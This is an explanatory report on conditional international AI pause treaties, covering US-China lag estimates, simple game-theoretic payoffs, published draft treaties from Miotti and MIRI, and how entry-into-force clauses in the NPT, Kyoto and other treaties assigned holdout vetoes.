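# AI pauses and safety treaties that take effect only when rival states join

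## What it means to sign now and be bound later

A conditional commitment is a promise made now whose duties begin only when a stated condition holds. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed such commitments on AI. A state would accept limits on building more powerful AI, but they would bind it only once the United States, China or other leading developers had accepted them too. Many of the proposals are for a pause, which here means a halt to building AI above a stated limit, for a fixed time or until some condition holds.

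The limits apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Companies train such a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it on specialised chips, while a program adjusts the billions of numbers inside it. Most drafters of AI treaties set their limits by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, gives the usual reasons. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect and count it. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the treaty proposals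 in the review set lower thresholds, some as low as 10²¹ FLOP.

The people behind these proposals worry most about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they think companies may build before anyone knows how to control it. They also worry that a state that stops alone would give up its lead and still be in danger, because a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten it as much as its own would have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the developers as stuck in a collective action problem, because if only the cautious ones stop, the rest carry on.

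### What a lone pause would cost in lead time

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues presented a draft agreement to be led by the United States and China. They estimated that an American pause alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expected a deal between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, to last until the next-closest developer caught up, probably a couple of years. They also said that nobody knows how far current frontier AI is from superintelligence.

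Later measurements are both above and below MIRI's estimate of six months. In May 2026, the US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted abilities to 35 models across 16 benchmarks, drew trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models, and measured the time between the lines. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked level with American models only two months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore changed the estimated gap by about six months, which is as large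 as MIRI's whole estimate.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated the Chinese model, released in June, as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking tasks, it matched an American model from February, a lag of four months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

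The newest estimate of the lag is shorter, at 93 days. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then setting the American frontier, had reached a score of 337 that many days before. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has the same score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model is released. Raschka counts only public models and notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, 93 days is too low.

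Observers disagree about whether China is catching up with America in AI. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and other American measures took effect. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), cites a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the top American model scores 65 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is twelfth with 47. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth until the company switched to harder tasks in October.

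All these figures measure how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that what the United States would lose by pausing depends instead on the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. China developed part of its capability itself and got part from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would have nothing new to distil, and they might catch up quickly but pull ahead slowly.

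Nobody has a good estimate of how much of China's AI progress is borrowed from American models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese firms extracted more than 44 million exchanges from Claude, largely through fraudulent accounts. The group concedes that benchmark data cannot show how much of the gains were borrowed and how much came from Chinese engineering.

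Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the US advantage in chips matters more than the number of months it is ahead. By this account, the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, enough to do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and later regain it. This argument supports slowing research while continuing to deploy AI. It applies only partly to a full halt, because the faster research that would regain the lead stops too. It also depends on China remaining short of chips.

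How much the exact number matters depends on how long a pause someone wants. Nearly all of these estimates seem to leave room for a two-month halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, for which the United States would likely need a deal with China whether the estimate is three months or eight.

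### Signature, ratification, entry into force

Such a deal would probably be a treaty, and a state becomes bound by a treaty in steps. Negotiators settle the text, and a minister or head of government signs it. For most large treaties, signing shows that the state intends to join but does not yet impose the main duties, although international law already forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's purpose. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, usually after approval at home. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must vote in favour before the president can ratify.

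A treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it only when it enters into force. Its text sets the condition for this, which can be a date, a number of ratifications, or ratification by particular states. Until then, a state that has completed every domestic step can still have almost no obligations under the treaty.

A state that makes a conditional commitment joins a treaty now but is bound only once its rivals join. Suppose a treaty halts large training runs and takes effect only after both the United States and China ratify it. If the United States ratifies in March and China in November, American companies may continue large training runs until November, when companies in both countries must stop. If China never ratifies, American companies do not have to stop.

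### Conditions about members, danger and compliance

The example contains a membership trigger, which is a condition on which states or how many have joined. The clause could read, "This treaty enters into force when the United States and China have both ratified it."

A risk trigger is a condition about how dangerous AI systems have become. A treaty clause with such a trigger might read, "Parties shall stop training any model that evaluators find able to help a novice make a biological weapon." A treaty with this clause may be in force for years, with inspections running, before any party has to stop training a model.

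Under a compliance condition, the limits depend on proof that rivals are keeping them. A clause might read, "Each party's halt continues only while inspectors confirm, every six months, that the other party is running no forbidden training." Signatures cannot satisfy this clause because they don't show what is happening inside a data centre.

One treaty can use all of these, and the phrase "conditional AI treaty" doesn't specify which ones a treaty uses. Some people use it to mean a treaty that takes effect only when China joins. The "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that Scholefield and colleagues recommend has a risk trigger instead. Models above a compute threshold must pass audits, and a network of government safety institutes can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. This protects a state from stopping before there is a reason to, but does nothing by itself for a state that fears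 stopping alone.

### Two states and four numbers

In a simple example of what a membership trigger achieves, states A and B each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for A. B's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 2 (later 4) | 1 |

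In the first case, racing while the other state holds back is worth 2. Mutual restraint is then the best result for both, and A would hold back if it were sure that B would too, but it isn't sure. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better only when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means p must be above one half. Two states that both want the 3 can therefore end up with 1 each because they distrust each other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

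Now suppose A signs a treaty that binds only if B signs too. If B signs, both hold back and A gets 3. If B doesn't, the treaty never takes effect, and A keeps racing and gets 1. If A refuses to sign, neither side is bound, so both race and A gets 1 whether or not B has signed. If the probability that B signs is q, signing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, to A, and refusing is worth 1. Signing is therefore better for A if q is above zero, and equally good if q is zero.

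With a conditional signature, A can no longer end up with the payoff of 0, because it never holds back alone. Suppose A thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that B will cooperate. Unconditional restraint is then worth 0.3 to A and racing is worth 1.1, so A races. If A can sign conditionally, signing is worth 1.2 and refusing is worth 1, so it signs.

If the 2 is replaced with a 4, racing against a rival who holds back becomes the best outcome of all, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Without a treaty, A now races however much it trusts B, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But signing conditionally is still worth 1 + 2q, compared with 1 for staying out. A cannot get the 4 by staying out, because B holds back only if A has signed.

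The choice between 2 and 4 as the payoff for racing while others pause matters once the treaty is in force. At 2, a state that secretly resumes racing does worse than the 3 it gets by complying, so it has no reason to cheat, whereas at 4 it gains. Which number is closer to the truth depends largely on whether the winner of the race could control what it had built. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody knows how to align superintelligence with human values, so in their view even 2 is too high. Someone who expects the winner to keep control and gain a decisive advantage over other states would choose 4.

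### Where the argument fails

The example gives both states the same poor prospects in a race. Suppose instead that A is confident, and believes it will reach a controllable superintelligence first with probability w. If getting there first is worth 4 and any other outcome of the race is worth 0, racing is worth 4w to A. The 1 in the table corresponds to a chance of one in four. Once w passes three quarters, racing is worth more than the 3 from mutual restraint, and A should not sign. The trigger does not protect such a state, because A would be worse off if B signed and the treaty took effect.

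Some influential Americans reason roughly this way. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation might let the United States and its allies "lock in a 12-24 month lead". House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese experts quoted in the report saw the American talk of slowing down as an effort to contain China. If they are right that limits would preserve the American lead, mutual restraint is not worth the same 3 to both sides, and the weaker state may refuse as well.

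The trigger can also start the treaty too early or too late. If it names only the United States and China, the limits begin while every other country is still free to race, and Scher and colleagues expect that arrangement to last a couple of years. Naming more states reduces this problem but lets any one of them keep the treaty from ever starting. Both sides keep racing while they wait, which the example treats as harmless because the 1 is still there however long the wait. If superintelligence is close, the 1 shrinks every month. This is the practical case for the opposite order, which Lifland favours. The United States would pause its AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard for a deal. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to keep racing. That plan accepts some risk of the 0 for a limited time to avoid waiting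 for a treaty that may never begin.

Another problem with risk triggers is that a threshold in FLOP goes out of date as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise it as often as every couple of months. Capability tests are also hard to interpret. The same review cites researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. A treaty that halted development after every pass would do so too often, and governments might stop obeying it after a few false alarms.

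A state could also cheat once the limits apply. If B signs, waits for A to stop and secretly carries on, A again gets 0. If c is the chance that this happens unnoticed, and both states otherwise comply, being in the treaty is worth 3(1 − c) to A and staying out is worth 1. With these numbers, A should join only if c is below two thirds.

In the version where racing alone is worth 4, suppose inspectors catch a violation by B with probability d, after which A resumes and both states get 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + 1d, or 4 − 3d, and honesty is worth 3, so B does better by complying once d exceeds one third. That threshold is low because the example assumes that A finds out before B has gained anything. If B is six months ahead when inspectors notice, it may keep much of the 4, and detection then has to be far more likely or far faster to deter cheating. The membership trigger affects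 neither the likelihood nor the speed of detection, so a treaty would need a compliance condition or an equivalent.

### From March 2023 to December 2026

The first widely noticed call for a halt was unconditional. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Nothing in the letter excused a lab whose rivals carried on, and nothing in it explained how to get "all key actors" to stop together. The labs did not pause. The main events since then are these:

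- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- November 2023: the first international AI safety summit, in Britain, and a proposed treaty capping training compute.
- January 2025: the first full *International AI Safety Report*.
- March 2025: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues.
- September 2025: the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
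- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence.
- November 2025: MIRI's draft agreement.
- July 2026: the AI 2040 report, with its call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as covered in Axios' *First look* (2026).
- September 2026: the call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.
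- November 2026: proposed principles for American legislation, from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.
- December 2026: the reply by Lifland, in favour of pausing first and negotiating with China afterwards.

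## Published AI treaty drafts and how states would join them

Campaigners and researchers have published several texts that governments could use as a starting point for an AI treaty. Some are short lists of components, and others are complete legal drafts with definitions, institutions and a withdrawal procedure. Three complete drafts, one from 2023 and two from 2025, ban training above the same amount of compute. They differ much more over who must join before the ban applies, and none has a simple clause delaying the treaty's entry into force until both the United States and China have ratified it.

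### Joint laboratories

An early proposal is the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a 2023 blueprint that Scholefield and colleagues credit to Tolga Bilge. Only a new international body, the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and even it could not go above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would also work on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals people intend.

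An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for much the same measures: compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve, a shared safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, a commission to monitor compliance, and "safe APIs". An API lets outside programmers use a model that runs on someone else's computers. Access to capable, safe models is meant to give countries less reason to race to build their own.

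A joint laboratory changes what a state gives up by joining. Under a plain ban, a state with a strong AI industry gives up its most advanced projects and gets only the assurance that others have done the same. Under TAISC, it would transfer the work to an institution in which it presumably has a say. Because the laboratory would have a monopoly, it would face no pressure to finish first and could test each model for as long as it liked. Bilge's upper limit also restricts how far it could go. But moving a model that nobody knows how to control from a company to an international laboratory does not in itself make it safer. Every member would also have to trust the laboratory's security, since one theft could give its results to a rival.

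### A ban that any two states can start

In November 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil published a full draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The draft draws on principles from TAISC, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Every member would have to ban AI systems above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems at or above a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Members would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright, regardless of how much compute they required. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Miotti and Wasil had separately proposed that an international consortium, much like Bilge's laboratory, be the only developer of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP,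 but their treaty makes no explicit exception for one.

Any state may sign the treaty, and a state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty takes effect 60 days after a second state deposits its instrument of ratification (the document declaring its consent) with the UN Secretary-General. If a state joins once the treaty is in effect, its duties begin 30 days after its own deposit.

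Suppose Canada deposits its ratification on 1 January and Japan on 1 March. The treaty takes effect on 30 April, and both countries must then enforce the ban, whatever the United States and China do.

The clause is riskier for a country that leads in AI. If the United States ratified first, it would have no duties until one other state followed. But if that state were Iceland, American companies would have to stop sixty days after Iceland's deposit, while Chinese companies carried on. The United States could then end up with the 0 from the earlier example, the payoff for holding back alone. A leading state needs a clause that names its rival. Requiring more ratifications would not solve the problem, since fifty states could ratify a treaty even if neither the United States nor China did.

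The two governments could get the same protection by agreeing to deposit their ratifications on the same day. Each government's commitment would then be conditional, but the condition would rest on a diplomatic understanding rather than on the treaty.

Early members would also lose access to existing models, because Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development and makes no exception for models that already exist. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed by mid-2025. Canadians and Japanese would have to give up all of them, while people elsewhere kept using them and companies elsewhere built stronger ones.

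Members also couldn't check on each other at first. They promise to report "large concentrations" of AI hardware, but Miotti doesn't define "large". They also promise to negotiate in good faith about an agency to verify compliance, so the ban could begin well before the agency exists. The low bar is still useful because it would let a few willing states set up yearly conferences and an emergency hotline that others could join later.

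### Plans from 2024

*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti and Bilge wrote it with Dave Kasten and James Newport for the campaign group ControlAI. Scholefield and colleagues cite it on what a limit should measure. Its four writers prefer training compute to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), again because compute is easier to monitor. They seem more hopeful about limits on the amount and quality of training data, but they left the details to future work.

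The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues and also covered in that review, defines its limits by level of risk, without numerical thresholds. An international laboratory would take over development above a "tolerable" level of risk. Above an "unacceptable" level, members would prohibit development until adequate means of control existed. This avoids relying on a FLOP threshold that could go out of date, but members would have to agree on how much risk is unacceptable, probably during a dispute about a particular model.

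A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on aims and procedures, then negotiate detailed duties in separate protocols. This could suit a government that fears stopping alone, because it could join the convention immediately and stay out of a protocol with strict limits until its rivals accepted it too. But joining only the convention commits a state to rather little.

### MIRI's two texts

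MIRI produced two complete drafts in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is the November agreement by Scher and colleagues. Each draft has fifteen articles, and long passages are almost identical.

In both texts, members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report the run in advance and accept monitoring. Further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Members must also keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is twice the cluster size that the book describes as clearly safe.

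Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the chip limit could therefore enter the monitored range quickly but would take years to break the training ban.

Miotti had chosen the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier, when that much compute would have produced a less capable model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. On that trend, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 would produce roughly what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when Miotti wrote. The limit is still below what some developers were already using. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues considered close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so repeating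 that run would be illegal.

Unlike Miotti's draft, both MIRI texts also restrict research, to stop better algorithms from undermining the limit. The stricter book version restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning and allows its inspectors to track the whereabouts of people who used to work on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues removed the tracking and narrowed the restriction to research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

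### A council of fifteen or a council of two

The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* creates an International Superintelligence Agency, with a yearly conference where each member state has one vote. A 15-seat executive council oversees the agency's staff. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and ten to elected states from around the world. Most council decisions need a simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the compute thresholds even if the United States and China both objected.

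Scher and colleagues replaced this with a council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and either country can veto proposals from the agreement's technical staff. They argue that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement is viable without both, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. In both texts, the head of the technical staff can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

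This arrangement protects the two leading countries from being outvoted, but it reduces other countries' influence. Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a language model with 10²³ FLOP. Under the book version, Brazil reports the run to the agency, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can ask for more time. Under the November text, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, so either can block it.

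The rules for amendments differ in the same way. In the book version, any member can block an amendment by voting against it. In the November text, amendments take effect as soon as the United States and China agree on them, and other members can only make recommendations. A state such as Brazil might therefore join because it liked the terms, and then have to accept different ones or leave.

Consensus also makes it harder to act against the United States or China. A majority of the 15-seat council could order a surprise inspection of an American data centre. On the two-member council, the United States would itself have to agree to the inspection and to any finding that it had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country check on the other with its own intelligence services.

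The American or Chinese government would probably find the November text easier to accept. A middle power, meaning a country with economic or diplomatic weight but no lead in frontier AI, would probably prefer the book version. Scher and colleagues concede that powerful countries, including the permanent members of the Security Council, will join only if it serves their interests. They let negotiators decide who else gets a seat.

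In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* described the November text as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later, with a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once and imagines the two countries working up to it through smaller steps.

### The clause missing from both MIRI texts

Neither MIRI text has an article on how states sign, ratify or accede, or on what brings the treaty into force. Yet both count deadlines from the date it enters into force. Members have 120 days to move their chip clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of them, and the first review conference takes place after three years.

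The same date separates old models from new ones. A company may keep running a model that existed before the treaty took effect, even if its training used far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but may add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. If a treaty takes effect a year after negotiators finish the text, companies have that year to build the largest models they can, and those models stay legal. The missing clause therefore affects both who has to stop and how capable the permitted models are.

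The gap is understandable because MIRI offered both texts as illustrations. In the book version, the drafters admit that they are "not policymakers" and not well versed in international law, and both texts leave many details to annexes. MIRI also expects governments to divide the contents among several treaties, as they did with nuclear weapons. Each treaty would need its own condition for taking effect, so chip tracking could begin before the training ban.

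Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty takes effect by default once all the states that negotiated it have consented to be bound. The United States never ratified the convention but treats much of it as customary law. If the United States and China negotiated the November agreement between themselves, it would take effect when both had consented, which amounts to a membership trigger. If a hundred countries negotiated the book version, all hundred would have to consent, so any one of them could block the treaty. Negotiators would almost certainly write a clause to avoid this.

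The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states before it could enter into force. That requirement could have served as a model for the three AI drafts, but none of them copies it, although Miotti and MIRI both borrowed from the NPT.

A clause would also have to specify which American decision counts. Scher and colleagues call their text an "Agreement" and mostly write what each party "does", where the book version has "shall". Diplomats often avoid "shall" in documents that they don't intend to be legally binding, but this one has parties, entry into force and a withdrawal procedure, so it reads as a binding treaty. American presidents can conclude some binding agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and China would want to know whether joining that way would count under the clause.

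### Which states each draft would bind first

Even without a clause, the institutions in MIRI's texts indicate which states must join first. The November agreement cannot work as written until both the United States and China have joined. If China stayed out, the council would have one member, and nobody could give the Chinese approval that every monitored training run needs. The book version could work without either country because the ten elected members of its council are enough for a quorum, so it could bind early joiners if negotiators added a clause like Miotti's.

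| Draft | Limits on training | Who may join | Entry into force | Kind of condition | Could it bind other states before the United States and China join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, safeguards from 10²¹ | Any state | 60 days after the second ratification | Membership trigger that any two states can meet | Yes |
| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring from 10²² | No joining clause, but a worldwide agency | No clause | None stated | Possibly, depending on the clause that negotiators add |
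| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring from 10²² | The United States and China first, others later | No clause | Implied membership trigger naming both countries | No, they found it together |

None of these drafts has a risk trigger like the one in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Once they are in force, the ban applies whether or not any model has proved dangerous.

### Conditions for lifting the limits

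The drafters wrote more about when the ban should end than about what should start it. Miotti would let the future agency lift the moratorium threshold once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for governments to consider. Alignment researchers would need a record of success over many years and agreement on which methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

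Before joining, a state also has to consider who would decide that these conditions had been met. In the book version, a council majority could approve higher thresholds even if a country objected that it was too early. In the November text, the United States and China would both have to agree, so either could keep the ban in place indefinitely. A country that was behind when the agreement began might refuse to lift the ban so that the leader couldn't pull ahead again, and the leader would have to consider that before signing.

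## Rules that decide when enough states have joined

Negotiators who wanted to use one of these drafts would have to write the missing clause on entry into force, and they could copy one of several designs from older treaties. A clause can require a minimum number of ratifications, ratification by named states, or members that together hold a certain share of something, such as emissions or computing power. Many treaties combine two of these. The design determines which states have a holdout veto, meaning the treaty cannot take effect without them.

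### Counting ratifications

Under a count, any large enough group of states can start the treaty, and usually no single state can stop it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, chose a count for the first binding international treaty on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Three months after it meets that condition, it takes effect on the first day of the next month. If it met the condition on 10 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

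Only the European Union has ratified the convention so far. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification in May, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories but no second ratification. The EU is not a member of the Council, so it counts towards the five ratifications required but not towards the three that must come from members. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have all signed, and if those four ratified, they could bring the convention into force without the United States, Britain or Japan, which have also signed.

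China would also be outside. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) includes China's absence among the reasons to question the convention's legitimacy, and thinks its value will depend on whether countries beyond Europe ratify. The convention can still serve its purpose with few members, because they promise to respect human rights when they use AI, and Uruguay can do some good by keeping that promise whatever China does. By contrast, a limit on training frontier models would achieve much less if the countries that train them stayed out.

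The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021, after fifty states had ratified it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, thinks the same could happen to a strict UN treaty on AI, with the United States and China refusing to sign. Javadi would still prefer a binding treaty with few members to none, because the members could then work to bring in the rest. That is reasonable if early members give up little. A country with no frontier AI companies gives up almost nothing by banning frontier training, so such countries would probably ratify first and supply the required number of ratifications.

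### Naming the states that must join

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. Negotiators chose the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty, and that appeared in official tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors (treaty text reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). This rule put Bangladesh and Peru on the list, giving each the same veto as the United States.

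Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. By March 2026, 178 states had ratified it, but these included only 35 of the 44 whose ratification is required for it to take effect. *Annex 2 States*, an older reference page, lists eight of the other nine: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The ninth is Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In September 2025, the ratifying states acknowledged that the prospect of entry into force "remains unclear".

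A treaty that requires every state on a long list to ratify can fail to take effect even when almost all of them are willing. If each of 44 states had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 per cent. With two named states it would be 96 per cent. The decisions are not actually independent, and this can lower the chance further. India and Pakistan are both on the list, as are the United States and China, and each of these governments can cite its rival's absence as a reason to wait.

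An AI treaty could copy the method by naming every country that had a large AI data centre on a certain date. That would give vetoes to governments whose only role in AI is hosting foreign companies' chips, and would leave out a country that built its first large data centre a year later.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only if three specific states ratified it: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. It also needed forty other ratifications, which could come from any signatories, according to the English text of the clause in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969). Each of the three could therefore block the treaty alone, but no other signatory could. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and the IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970) gives its starting date as 5 March 1970, twenty months later.

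China and France were not on that short list, although both had nuclear weapons and met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. If the drafters had named all five nuclear powers, the treaty might not have taken effect until 1992, when China and France joined. The three listed powers accepted being bound while the other two stayed out, presumably because they had far more weapons. An American government worried about being overtaken by China could not as easily accept leaving China off the list in an AI treaty, though it could accept leaving off most other countries, at least at first.

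### How Russia got a veto over the Kyoto Protocol

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The protocol could take effect only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. To calculate this share, the negotiators adopted a table of emissions, in which the United States had 36.1 per cent of the total, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4.

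If the threshold is T per cent, a state can block the treaty alone when its share is greater than 100 − T per cent. For Kyoto that meant more than 45 per cent, and no country had a share that large when the protocol opened for signature.

Then the United States refused to ratify. The remaining countries had 63.9 per cent between them and could spare only 8.9 points, so Russia, with 17.4 per cent, could block the treaty alone. When Australia, with 2.1 per cent, refused as well, the margin fell to 6.8 points and Japan also had a veto, until it ratified in 2002. In general, if states with a combined share of h have already refused, another state with share s can block the treaty when s is greater than 100 − T − h. Each refusal makes it easier for the remaining states to block the treaty, and negotiators who look only at the clause they are drafting will miss these later vetoes.

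The required number of states mattered much less than the required share of emissions. According to Cliffipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Iceland was the 55th state to ratify, in 2002, and its share of the emissions in the table rounds to zero. Russia's ratification in November 2004 met the emissions requirement, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. By waiting, Russia had gained bargaining power. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia had little to lose from the limits themselves, because they allowed it to emit as much as in 1990 and its emissions had fallen steeply when the Soviet economy collapsed.

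The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a similar clause, requiring 55 states and 55 per cent of emissions, but it counts emissions worldwide. The United States and China, with about 38 per cent between them, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. Even together they could not have blocked it. They coordinated anyway, which suggests that two rivals can arrange to ratify together even when a treaty does not require it. However, the agreement let each country choose its own target, so neither risked much if the other did nothing.

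### A share of the world's AI compute

Compute is the natural quantity to measure for an AI treaty. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China at 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for all other countries. Suppose these were the official figures and a treaty took effect once its members held a certain share of the world's AI compute.

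| Threshold | Who can block it alone | Smallest group that can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 25%, up to 75% | United States | The United States alone |
| 80% | United States | The United States and half of the rest |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | United States and China | The United States and China |
| Above 90% | United States and China | The United States, China and some of the rest |

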